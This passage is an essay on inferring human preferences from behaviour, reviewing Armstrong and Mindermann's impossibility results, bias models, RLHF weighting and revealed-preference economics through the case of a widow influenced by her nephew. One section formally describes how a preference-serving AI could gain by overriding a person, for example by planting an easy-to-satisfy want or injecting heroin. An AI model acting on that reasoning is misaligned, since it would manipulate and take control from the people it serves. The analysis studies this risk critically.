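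Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Suppose the simplest pair compatible with Ruth's policy needs a program of a million bits. A few more lines can make that program apply the planner to the reward function, which produces the policy, and then turn the policy into "want nothing and do this" or "want to do exactly this". If those lines take 300 bits, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,300 bits, while no compatible pair needs fewer than a million. The figures are invented, but the reasoning works for any length.

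The proof of this step assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible account of Ruth is the single character 0 and every other account is extremely long. In a reasonable language, short programs can apply a planner to a reward function, find the highest number in a list or change a number's sign. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general, though ordinary programming languages do all of these things in a line or two.

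They also prove, on the same condition, that simplicity cannot rule out a pair with every want reversed. This result is more worrying because it applies even to a sensible account of a person. A perceptive friend's account of Ruth would include her dislike of risk, her fondness for her nephew and her particular weaknesses. If every want is reversed, so that she longs to lose her savings and be rid of her nephew, and the planner is reversed too, so that she works steadily against her own wishes, the choices are identical and the program barely changes. Even an exact count of the program's length wouldn't reliably favour the friend's account, since a program that looks for the lowest number is about as short as one that looks for the highest.

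Other ways of measuring simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as program length, the indifferent planner is still about as simple as before, because it only runs Ruth's policy. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't exclude it either, since a reward of zero everywhere is as simple as possible. Requiring a simple planner allows the greedy one. A rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would probably still allow a Ruth who is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

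So useless explanations are close to being the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann can conclude that simplicity would favour one of them only if the sensible explanation is clearly longer, which they support with informal arguments and a conjecture. An accurate account of a person has to quantify every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to say how much more, and for whom. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their view of what was rational after a researcher argued with them. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of reading wants from behaviour without finding one.

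These arguments give good reason to think the sensible account is complicated, but they leave a gap, because Ruth's behaviour is complicated too. If her brain contains something like wants and something like a planner, the shortest program for her behaviour might use both. The degenerate pairs would then have to include the sensible pair, which would make them slightly longer. The best reply is that wants and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, as Armstrong argues in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. The sensible account includes how far each of Ruth's choices falls short of what she wants, which her policy leaves out. Many such accounts can fit the same behaviour, and *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives six that lead to identical bids for chocolate. Picking one takes extra bits unless some short recipe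 recovers the biases from the behaviour.

The reviewer who preferred the simplicity argument objected that the draft assumed this step, and raised the paper's score after reading the reply. The published paper still labels the step a conjecture, which seems right. If the conjecture is false, Occam's razor might rule out the three degenerate pairs, but the mirror image of the friend's account would still be a close rival to it.

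### A model of an overridden person

Planners and reward functions can also describe manipulation directly, because a full explanation of a person must cover what she does when somebody drugs, deceives or frightens her. Armstrong and Mindermann build a small model of this in an appendix, in which an AI influences the person.

Every situation in the model has two versions, normal and overridden, which differ only in how the person behaves. In the normal version she follows her usual policy, which in the model is the best one for her reward function R. In the overridden version she follows the best policy for a different reward function, Rₐ, which the AI picks. The AI acts once, at the start, either leaving her alone or overriding her, and she stays in that version permanently.

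The model considers two planners. The planner pᵣ is fully rational in both versions. The planner p₀ is rational in the normal version, but in the overridden one it produces the planted behaviour whatever she wants. There are also two reward functions. One is R itself, which is the same in both versions. The other is the "twisted" reward function T, which matches R in the normal version and Rₐ in the overridden one. Three of the four combinations fit her behaviour:

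- (pᵣ, T): she is rational throughout, and the override changed what she wants.
- (p₀, T): the override took control of her behaviour and, by coincidence, made her do exactly what she now wants.
- (p₀, R): her wants never changed, and the override makes her act against them.

The fourth, (pᵣ, R), fails because it predicts that she would behave the same way in both versions.

Armstrong and Mindermann then define overriding through regret. Let V(R, a) be the reward, by the standard of R, that the person's behaviour earns on average after the AI takes action a. Then

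Regret(a) = [the largest V(R, b) for any action b open to the AI] − V(R, a)

An action overrides someone's reward function R if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour has high regret as measured by R. If she is left alone, her behaviour has no regret, because the model starts from the assumption that her usual policy is the best one for R.

An earlier post, Armstrong's *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values* (2017), gives a numerical example. An AI can secretly inject someone with heroin. Without the injection the person chooses a feast, and with it they choose more heroin. Measured by enjoyment, meaning pleasure that most people would endorse as genuine, the feast is worth 1/2 and the heroin 0. Measured by raw pleasure, the heroin is worth 1. Two accounts of what the person wants fit every choice they make. In the first, they want enjoyment throughout, and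 the injection leaves them worse off by 1/2. In the second, their wants are twisted, so that enjoyment counts without the injection and pleasure counts after it. The injection is then worth 1 and leaving them alone only 1/2, so an AI that serves them should inject.

Armstrong says in the post that the model can represent overriding but cannot show that it is happening. Somebody could just as well describe people as heroin lovers who act irrationally whenever they don't take it. The model's designers labelled one version of each situation as normal, and an observer of real people would have to choose that label.

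Regret is also an awkward measure of manipulation. If Ruth has biases, leaving her alone with them also produces some regret, so by this definition an AI that fails to make her more rational may be overriding her. And if her nephew tricked her into an investment that suited her perfectly, the definition would not count this as overriding her, even though he bypassed her judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their model does not capture mental integrity or self-determination. The 2017 post suggests testing instead whether the person's behaviour would change if their wants did. An incompetent person with different wants would make different mistakes, while an overridden person would do the same thing whatever they wanted. This test is closer to what people mean by manipulation, but its result depends on the planner, which the choices do not reveal.

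### An observer that gains by overriding

An AI that tries to serve someone's wants may still have a reason to override them. Suppose the AI is nearly certain that R is the true reward function but gives a small probability ε to the twisted one. If it leaves the person alone, she gets the best that R allows. If it overrides her, the expected reward is

ε × (what the planted behaviour earns by Rₐ) + (1 − ε) × (what it earns by R)

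and the AI is free to pick whichever Rₐ makes this largest. Say Ruth gets 10 units of what she wants when nobody interferes. The assistant could plant in her a passion for pressing the bank's green button, which is so easy to satisfy that it earns 100 units by its own standard and costs her old wants only half a unit. If ε is 1%, planting the passion is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, and the assistant should do it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else.

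An AI that knows R for certain can also have a motive if the person is irrational. Suppose Ruth's biases limit her to 8 units, while a perfectly rational pursuit of the same wants would bring her 10. The assistant gains 2 units by taking over her behaviour and pursuing those wants for her. Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences should not obey every order. Armstrong and Mindermann draw the unpleasant corollary that such a robot would take control away from the person. An assistant that found Ruth inconsistent would have more reason to take over, and the letters alone are enough to make her inconsistent.

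### Ruth alone, and Ruth beside her nephew

The same model fits Ruth's evenings with the losing-year letter, with the nephew as the influencer, since she declines to sign when alone and signs when he is beside her.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017) reduces this kind of case to a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button. The switch could represent forced brain surgery, release from tiresome social obligations, or a change in which button gives the machine pleasure. Even reading the machine's whole program gives no grounds for choosing between these interpretations.

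At least six accounts of Ruth predict exactly the same choices:

| Account | What Ruth wants | How her wants become choices | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | The deposit, whoever is there | Rationally when alone; beside her nephew she signs whatever she wants | Keep the deposit |
| Freed | The fund, whoever is there | Rationally beside her nephew; alone she declines whatever she wants | Move to the fund |
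| Two tastes | The deposit when alone, the fund when he is there | Rationally in both cases | Depends on whose company she is in |
| Lucky | The deposit when alone, the fund when he is there | Rationally when alone; beside him she signs whatever she wants, which happens to suit her | Depends on whose company she is in |
| Habit | Nothing | She does what she does whatever she wants | No option is better than another |
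| Contrary | The fund when alone, the deposit when he is there | She always takes the option she wants less | The opposite of whatever she chooses |

The freed Ruth acts on her own preference only when her nephew is there. Perhaps her late husband managed the money for forty years and thought funds were for fools, and when she is alone she still can't bring herself to go against him. Her nephew's company gives her the courage to do what she has long wanted. If signing is worth 1 to her and declining is worth 0, her regret is 0 on the evenings with him and 1 on the evenings alone, so by Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, leaving her alone overrides her. For the overridden Ruth, who values the deposit at 1 and the fund at 0, the regret figures are reversed. An assistant that treated the choices she makes alone as genuine would therefore protect the overridden Ruth but fail the freed one.

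Every account in the table predicts both choices with certainty. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is therefore 1, and the assistant's odds between them will be the same after a thousand evenings as they were at the start. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices can similarly fail to distinguish a user with a fixed bias from an unbiased user in a different environment. Watching Ruth in new company doesn't help by itself either. If she also signed beside a niece who earns no commission, the overridden account could explain this by supposing that she gives in to any relative, and the freed account by supposing that any relative gives her courage.

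### How people manage it

People judge one another's wants and weaknesses every day and are often right. Ruth's sister might need only one evening with the two of them to form an opinion, and the neighbours would probably agree. If the theorem were as strong as it sounds, such accurate judgments should be impossible.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to people as well as machines, so the sister must be starting from more than Ruth's choices and a taste for simple explanations. She must also be using what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody could learn these from observing behaviour alone. Since people's judgments often agree, they must share many of these assumptions. This is in slight tension with the earlier argument that an account of Ruth must be complicated,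 which relied on people disagreeing about what is rational. Both can be true if people agree about easy cases and disagree about hard ones. Ruth may be a hard case, and her sister and her nephew would probably choose different rows of the table.

A few assumptions rule out most of the explanations of Ruth's choices. If people generally want things and try to get them, the habitual and contrary accounts are ruled out. If what a woman wants for her old age doesn't depend on who is in the room, so are the two tastes and the lucky coincidence. That leaves the accounts in which Ruth was overridden or freed. To choose between them, the assistant could assume that people judge an investment better when nobody on commission is sitting next to them, which would leave only the account in which she was overridden. Each of these assumptions is plausible, but each could be wrong about Ruth. The last one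 would give the wrong answer for the widow who needed company to stand up to her husband's memory. The assistant can check the commission, but Ruth's behaviour can't show that it should count against her signature.

The theorem doesn't specify how many such assumptions an AI would need, or where it would get them. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) rejects the view that nobody can know anything about what other people want, and describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, programmers label a few examples, such as a case of anchoring that counts as a bias. The AI learns from these roughly what a preference is, and can then use all the novels and psychology papers ever written as evidence. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled in the brain that a few labels don't separate them, so the AI's category of "preference"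 fits the labelled examples but goes wrong on others.

Without some grasp of what a preference is, an AI could not solve this problem by reading more or becoming more intelligent, because it would have to treat everything people write or say as just more behaviour. When Ruth says "I want the fund" in her nephew's company, all six accounts can explain it. She may say it because he has overridden what she wants, or because he has freed her and it is true. The AI could try to copy the sister's way of reading people, but it would first have to identify that skill among everything else in the sister's head, which is the same problem again.

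The theorem is about behaviour, so an observer who could see how Ruth reaches a decision might do better. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the better cards. These opposite wants lead to the same move. Someone who could read her reasoning as a program might see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and so whether she wants to win or lose. But they would have to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and brains don't have such labels.

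## Modelling the person's biases

Ruth's sister can guess what Ruth wants because she has some idea of the mistakes Ruth makes. Similarly, if programmers tell an AI which mistakes people make, it can look for preferences that, combined with those mistakes, would produce the choices it has observed. Programmers have to supply this information because the AI can't learn it from behaviour alone.

### Starting from a known list of mistakes

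*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models two kinds of mistake, false beliefs and giving in to temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value and k measures impatience. With k = 1, $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.20 today and $110 in 31 days about $3.40, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is worth its full value and the $110 only $55, so the person takes the $100.

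In their main example, Alice sets off on foot for lunch at a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead, although another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would have gone to the closer branch, and if she had preferred the café throughout, she would have kept walking. Temptation explains why she headed for the café and then stopped. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café lunch 10, and she divides each value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. The closer branch is four steps away, the other branch five and the café seven. At the start, a doughnut is worth 6/5 = 1.2 at the closer branch and 6/6 = 1 at the other, while the lunch is worth 10/8 = 1.25, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut is worth 6 and the lunch, two steps further on, about 3.3,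 so she goes in.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that considers many possible people, who differ in their wants, beliefs, impatience, foresight and tendency to make random slips. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. The result for Alice is that she is either very erratic or open to temptation. If she is open to temptation, she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not so much more that she would have walked past the shop.

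They also gave the program a record of three lunches by one person, two at the doughnut shop and one at the café. Despite this, the program gave a 59% probability to a preference for the café, because on the way there the person had taken a long detour around the doughnut shop, as someone who knows their own weakness might. A version of the program that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café lunch as a random mistake.

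The walkers were imaginary, so nobody could check the program's answers against their real preferences. Evans and colleagues compared the answers with people's judgments instead. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 27 thought the walker preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree with the program's answer, but it does show that many of them did more than count lunches.

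When 120 people had evidence that the walker liked the café, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of routes like Alice's. Another 71 people had no such evidence and wrote their own explanations. They tended to suggest ordinary preferences and ignorance, for example that the walker didn't know about the closer branch. The program's ranking matched theirs. So the same walk can look like weakness or ignorance, depending on what else the observer knows. Similarly, Ruth may have signed because she gave in to her nephew or because she didn't know about his commission.

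The list needs another entry to cover the green button, which works through attention. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model people who plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings. Including an object takes mental effort, so it is worth doing only if leaving the object out would lead to a worse plan, but habit and eye-catching features also affect what people include. They simulated 1,000 drivers on a grid with traffic cones, parked cars and ice, and tried to infer each driver's habits of attention from 125 drives.

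In the driving simulation, a habit of ignoring cones could be detected fairly well, but a habit of ignoring parked cars was harder to detect. The penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times that for hitting a cone, so most drivers paid attention to the cars whatever their habits. Ruth's weakness for green buttons might similarly be obvious when she picks a ringtone and hard to see when a mistake would be expensive, although simulated drivers are weak evidence about a real pensioner. The simulation also treated the drivers' wants as known, which the assistant can't do with Ruth's.

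If the observer has the right list of biases, a person's mistakes can even help show what they want. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole between a person and two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so watching them doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the reward they prefer, so the observer can tell which one it is.

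If the list of biases is wrong, the inferred wants can be absurd. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer whose list contains only impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a helpful AI might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. An assistant whose list left out deference to relatives would misread Ruth's evenings with her nephew in the same way.

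### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody has a complete list of people's mistakes, so Rohin Shah (who discussed Wei Dai's posts) and colleagues tried to learn the mistakes instead. They trained a neural network as the planner, which predicts what a person will do given a map and a reward function. To infer what someone wants, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward function until the predictions matched the person's behaviour.

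Modelling the person's biases needed two extra assumptions. The first was that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough on its own, because a person who always pursued the opposite of what they want would also plan the same way in every task. The second was either that people are close to rational or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

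They tested both versions on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The people were rational, impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and they simulated each type with and without random slips. The score is the reward an AI would earn for the person by acting on the inferred wants, as a percentage of the maximum.

| How the observer models the planner | Average over all types | Rational person | Rational person with random slips |
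|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, assumes perfect rationality | 67 | 87 | 9 |
| Neural network, assumes rationality with random slips | 80 | 74 | 91 |
| Neural network, learns from tasks with known wants | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| Neural network, starts out rational and then adjusts | 85–86 | 86–89 | 88–91 |
| Neural network, adjusts without starting out rational | −4 to 3 | −4 to 3 | −3 to 3 |
| Exact calculation, assumes rationality | 72 | 98 | 9 |

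The learned planners beat the fixed assumptions on average, but the method was useless without a second assumption. A neural network plans only approximately, and this lowered the score by 11 or 12 points for the rational person, where an exact calculation scored 98. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. That seems a little harsh on their method, since the exact calculation fell to 9 when the person made random slips.

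Neither of the extra assumptions fits Ruth's case well. If the assistant assumes she is close to rational, the best-fitting account is that she wants the deposit when alone and the fund when her nephew is there, because that account treats neither choice as a mistake. An assumption that makes sense for ordinary biases therefore favours the manipulator. The other assumption, that she plans the same way in every task, is more promising. The assistant may know, for instance, that Ruth wants the cheaper of two identical phone contracts, and could study the mistakes she makes when choosing between them. This would help only if she made the same mistakes about her savings with her nephew beside her. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of one planner for all tasks very strong, because people probably have different biases in different areas.

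### Work from 2025 and 2026

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, drop the planner because they argue that a wrong model of the person does too much harm. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that a wrong model almost always leads to wrong conclusions about what the person wants, and Hong and colleagues (2023) showed that in some settings even tiny errors in the model can cause enormous errors in the inferred wants. Schwarzer and colleagues instead train a network to infer wants directly from behaviour, using many examples in which the wants are known.

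In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the target, without touching the object. The network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. A robot trained on the rewards it inferred scored 0.82, where 0 means that the object stays as far from the target as it began and 1 means that it is at the target throughout. A robot trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and methods that copy demonstrations or assume they are competent scored 0 or less. The network also worked with arms that always reached for the mirror image of the target. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum for every type of person.

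This method could handle the contrary Ruth, who always picks the option she wants less, provided the training data included enough people like her, labelled with their true wants. The overridden Ruth is harder. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data, the inferred reward function approaches the probability-weighted average of the reward functions that could explain the observed behaviour. If an overridden person signs no matter what she wants, her signature adds no information about her wants, and the network can only estimate what people who sign in such circumstances typically want.

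This would still be a useful answer, but somebody would first have to find out what thousands of manipulated savers really wanted. In the robot tasks, the programmers had specified the goals. The method also assumes that new cases come from the same mixture as the training examples, so it could fail if the nephew invents a new trick. It also needs a lot of data. In a version of the object-moving task with misleading demonstrations, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.02 when the researchers cut the data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each.

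Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep people's choices but trust some of them less. The usual model in RLHF says that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward function, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number β measures reliability. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at higher values the person picks the better answer more consistently. Developers normally use one β for everybody. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability D that a bias had affected each choice, and then set

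β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a choice with a 30% probability of bias got a β of about 0.95, and one with a 50% probability got about 0.05.

The experiment used about 29,000 test questions covering 29 known biases, each with a correct answer and an answer that the bias makes tempting. The simulated raters chose the tempting answer three times out of four. After training on these ratings with a fixed β, a language model answered about 1.7% of the questions correctly. When trained with the adjusted β, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 42.4% before this training.

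The gain depended on whether the judging model could recognise the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it spotted more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it could barely detect. The judge also needed to look at the choice itself. On a smaller set of questions, weighting by the choice gave 54.6% correct answers, while weighting only by whether the situation was likely to cause bias gave 9.4%, no better than a fixed β. People sometimes choose well in situations that mislead most others, and those choices are especially informative.

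Unlike these questions, whether Ruth should want the fund has no right answer. A low weight also discards a choice without correcting it. If the judge distrusts whatever Ruth signs beside her nephew, the assistant will learn almost entirely from her evenings alone, which would fail her if she chooses more freely with him there. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret choices only where decades of experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defence is good for mistakes about probability but weaker when an aunt wants to please her nephew.

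They also assume that people have true preferences underneath their biases, which Ghafouri and colleagues dispute. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, that may be a weak preference worth learning from. The person may also have no preference and be following the wording or order of the options, and the usual models can't tell these cases apart. The difference matters in practice. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

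Ruth may also be changing her mind because she is still finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone like this. If the observer knows only that the person's choices get closer to the best option over time, it can work out their favourite by predicting that they will repeat their last choice, but it can't work out how much they like the other options. For example, someone who has the same lunch every day may love it or be indifferent to everything on the menu.

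The observer can learn more if the person picks better options more often but still sometimes picks worse ones, as in the formula with β. With two options, the difference in reward is then

(1/β) × ln(share of choices for the first / share for the second)

so if Ruth picks the fund 75 times out of 100 and β is 1, the fund is worth about ln 3, or 1.1, more to her than the deposit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the error of such estimates shrinks as the observations accumulate, as long as the person keeps trying every option and learns quickly enough. But they assume that what the person is learning is what they really want. If the nephew works on Ruth patiently for a year, her choices will settle down in just the same way, and the assistant will read the result as her true preference.

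### How people judge one another

Horter and colleagues' judge probably works because its training text is full of people discussing one another's mistakes. Armstrong had earlier proposed that, since people seem to use similar mental models to understand themselves and others, an AI take its normative assumptions directly from those models.

In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong tests the idea against three imaginary ways of changing the price people will pay for chocolate. In the first, people hear an irrelevant random number before making an offer, and they offer more when the number is higher. In the second, the seller is either polite or very rude, and people offer the rude seller less. In the third, the chocolate is either delicious or disgusting. In each case, changing one detail changes the price, so an observer who saw only prices would have no reason to treat the cases differently.

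Yet almost everyone would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the taste a preference. Nobody argues that people simply enjoy paying prices close to numbers they have just heard. People disagree about the rude seller, because manners don't change the chocolate but buyers may reasonably care whom they buy from. A commenter wondered whether a rude seller who stays in business must have excellent chocolate, in which case the rudeness would be useful information.

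Armstrong's *Anchoring vs Taste* (2019) then gives a small model that splits the buyer into two parts. A modeller builds a picture of the choice and picks out what matters, and an assessor prices whatever the modeller passes to it. Both parts receive everything the buyer sees and hears, so the assessor can also respond to things the modeller left out.

Suppose the buyer watches a film clip before naming a price. In one version, someone spins a wheel that lands on either £0.01 or £100. In the other, someone bites into the chocolate, and the buyer sees whether it contains nuts. The buyer offers £1 after seeing the low number or the plain chocolate, and £3 after seeing the high number or the nuts. In the wheel version, the modeller passes the assessor only the question of what the chocolate is worth, but the number still affects the assessor. In the bite version, the modeller also passes on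 whether the chocolate contains nuts.

Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that anything the modeller doesn't pass on is not part of what the buyer wants. Under this assumption, the wheel is a source of bias and the nuts are probably a matter of preference, which is what most people would say.

A second buyer could name the same prices with the inner workings reversed, so that the modeller passes on the number from the wheel but not the nuts. By the same rule, this buyer cares about the number and has an irrational bias towards nuts. Armstrong accepts this conclusion but says that such a buyer wouldn't be human. People use their experience of themselves and others to judge which kind of buyer they are dealing with, and the AI would have to rely on that experience too.

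### Ruth's three flips

The green button is the easiest of Ruth's flips for this model. If asked to describe the choice on the bank's website, she would mention fees, growth and the risk of losing money, but not the button's colour. The colour affects her choice but is not part of how she understands it, so it counts as a bias under the model, and few people would disagree.

The letters are harder because they can change Ruth's picture of the fund as well as her feeling about it. If only her feeling changes, the wording's effect is a bias. But after reading about the nine good years she may not think about losses at all, while after the other letter she may think of the losing year first. By Armstrong's rule, losses would then matter to her on one evening and not on the other. It is more natural to say that she cares about losses on both evenings and overlooked them on one, but this requires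 an assumption that the rule doesn't contain.

Her nephew's case is similar to the rude seller's. If Ruth signs because she thinks it would help him, the model counts his interests among the things she wants. If his presence only makes her flustered and eager to end the evening, the model treats his effect as a bias. The assistant would have to know which of these happened.

Even with a full view of Ruth's thinking, the model would miss some of the nephew's best methods. It would detect his choice of the evening after a friend's funeral, because grief can affect her judgment without being a reason for choosing the fund. But he can also remark that a responsible aunt would have settled her affairs by now. Ruth may then think of signing as the responsible thing to do, weigh that up and sign. Because responsibility was part of her own picture of the choice, the rule would count it as one of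 her wants, just as it would an honest argument about inflation. The rule takes no account of how a consideration entered her picture.

The rule has the opposite weakness when the commission is hidden. Ruth doesn't know about the commission, so it can't be in her picture, and under the rule it has nothing to do with what she wants, though she might be furious to find out. The rule would at least have to require that the picture be reasonably complete, and someone would have to decide what a complete picture of a savings decision contains.

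The assistant also can't see Ruth's thinking, and it has no labelled diagram of it like the one Armstrong drew for the buyer. It could ask her for her reasons instead, but it would then also have to assume that her account is accurate, and she might sincerely repeat the reason her nephew gave her.

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong mentions the related assumption that people's regrets are accurate. If Ruth says the next morning that she wishes she hadn't signed, the assistant could count the signature as a mistake. This would help if the nephew had merely worn her down. But if he had convinced her that she was being responsible, she might never regret it. She might also regret a decision that was entirely her own if the fund had a bad first year.

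## Recovering a preference from choices made under different frames

The assistant can't see enough of Ruth's thinking to model her biases. Economists have the same trouble with shoppers and employees, and some no longer try to explain every choice. They assume that people want whatever they choose under every frame. When choices change with the frame, they either leave the preference open or put limits on what it could be. The assumption is also normative, since a habit or a planted wish can survive every change of frame. But it is fairly modest, and it yields numerical estimates.

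### Keeping the choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe every choice by the options available and an "ancillary condition", meaning anything about the situation that may affect the choice but doesn't matter when judging the result. This covers the frame and could cover the company Ruth is in. They call option x unambiguously chosen over option y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available.

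Suppose the bank adds a second fund, identical to the first except for higher fees. Ruth never picks it when the cheaper fund is on offer, whichever letter she has read and whoever is in the room, so her choices rank the cheaper fund above the more expensive one. She picks the cheaper fund over the deposit on some evenings and the deposit on others, so her choices rank neither above the other. If Ruth's money were in the more expensive fund, the assistant could safely move it to the cheaper one, but her choices would give it no reason to move money between the cheaper fund and the deposit.

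The rule never produces a circular ranking, even when a person's choices are inconsistent. Someone may pick a over b, b over c, and c over a, but when all three are available they have to pick one, and the rule can't rank either of the others above it. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options.

The rule can produce a range of values as well as a ranking. In a 2016 restatement, Bernheim imagines a man with two football tickets. The lowest price he would accept for them varies with the frame but always lies between $50 and $60. Using the tickets is then worth between $50 and $60 to him, and the rule provides no basis for a narrower range.

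The word "never" makes the rule cautious, but it also lets a single choice erase a ranking. Suppose Ruth has declined the fund on 99 evenings and her nephew gets her to sign on the hundredth. The rule used to rank the deposit above the fund, and now it ranks neither above the other. Her nephew would have to get her to choose the fund every time to put it ahead, but one success is enough to erase the old ranking. A single mistake by Ruth would also erase it.

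Going by the majority of her choices would avoid this, but Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with it. The majority depends on how the observer counts, and a person may think most clearly in a rare situation. A majority rule would also favour the nephew if he visited often enough.

### Which choices to leave out

The ranking therefore depends heavily on which choices count. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misperceived the options, for example by overlooking some of them, forgetting a fact or wrongly predicting the consequences. In their example, someone picks x after hearing the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read, the first choice is the better guide to their preference. Evidence for discarding a choice can come from sources other than choices, including tests of what the person knew.

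Bernheim's more exact definition counts a choice as a mistake if the person's understanding of the options conflicts with information available to them, and they would choose differently in a setting where they understood the options. Norma has looked inside two boxes but later misremembers what they hold. She picks the yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas, but it holds pears, and she would rather have the apples in the red box. Her choice was a mistake if she says she forgot about the pears, but if she says only that she would have been happier with apples, she may have changed her mind. This is a stricter use of regret than taking Ruth's word the next morning.

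This standard is also stricter than the one some economists have used. Chetty, Looney and Kroft, who added tax to supermarket price tags, treated purchases made with the new tags as the better guide to what shoppers wanted. Bernheim objects that the shoppers already knew about the tax, so the old tags may not have misled them. The new tags may have made them think about handing money to the government, and so weigh the same purchase differently. By this standard, both of Ruth's answers to the bank's letters count unless she misunderstood one of them. If, after reading either letter, she can say that the fund loses money in one year out of ten, the assistant has to accept that she judges it differently on different evenings.

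Choices made under most kinds of pressure from an influencer would also pass this test. If the nephew tells Ruth that the fund can't lose money, and she believes him despite having the bank's letter in a drawer, her signature is a mistake and the assistant can discard it. It might also discard what she signs after a friend's funeral, if a few factual questions show that she wasn't taking anything in. But if he makes her feel guilty while she understands the fund, her signature counts. The hidden commission doesn't make it a mistake either, because the test compares her understanding with the information available to her, and nobody has told her about the commission.

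Bernheim and Rangel remark that anyone studying all conceivable choices would have to remove situations that confuse or manipulate people, and a footnote allows for impairments that stop people from doing what they want. Either remark could cover the nephew, but they develop a test only for confusion. To discard Ruth's signature, the assistant would first have to know that he had manipulated her, which is what it was trying to find out.

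It could instead look for a setting that it has reason to trust. In another of Bernheim's examples, a man who knows little about finance saves nothing on his own and 10% of his income after seeing advertisements with happy pensioners on cruise ships. When an adviser explains the consequences without recommending anything, he saves 8%, and he would pick 10% over nothing. His choices with the adviser are the reliable guide, so the advertisements did him some good. Ruth could see an adviser too. This would expose a nephew who relied on her confusion, but her guilt may still affect what she chooses.

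Some influence can be detected by comparing people's choices between two descriptions of exactly the same thing. Bernheim reports an experiment with Ambuehl and Lusardi that compared what people would pay for equivalent investments, such as $10 growing by 6% a day for 15 days and a promise of $24 in 15 days. A course on compound interest improved people's knowledge and moved their valuations in the right direction on average, but their decisions were no better overall. The motivational parts of the course had changed their behaviour and the explanations had not, so people adjusted their valuations indiscriminately. Ruth's fund and deposit are not equivalent, so the assistant has no such benchmark for them.

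### Estimating what a group wants

An economist often sees each person choose only once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what an observer can still learn about a group that meets one of two frames, given four assumptions:

- What people want doesn't depend on the frame.
- Which frame a person meets has nothing to do with what they would choose, as if somebody had drawn lots.
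- Consistent choosers want what they choose.
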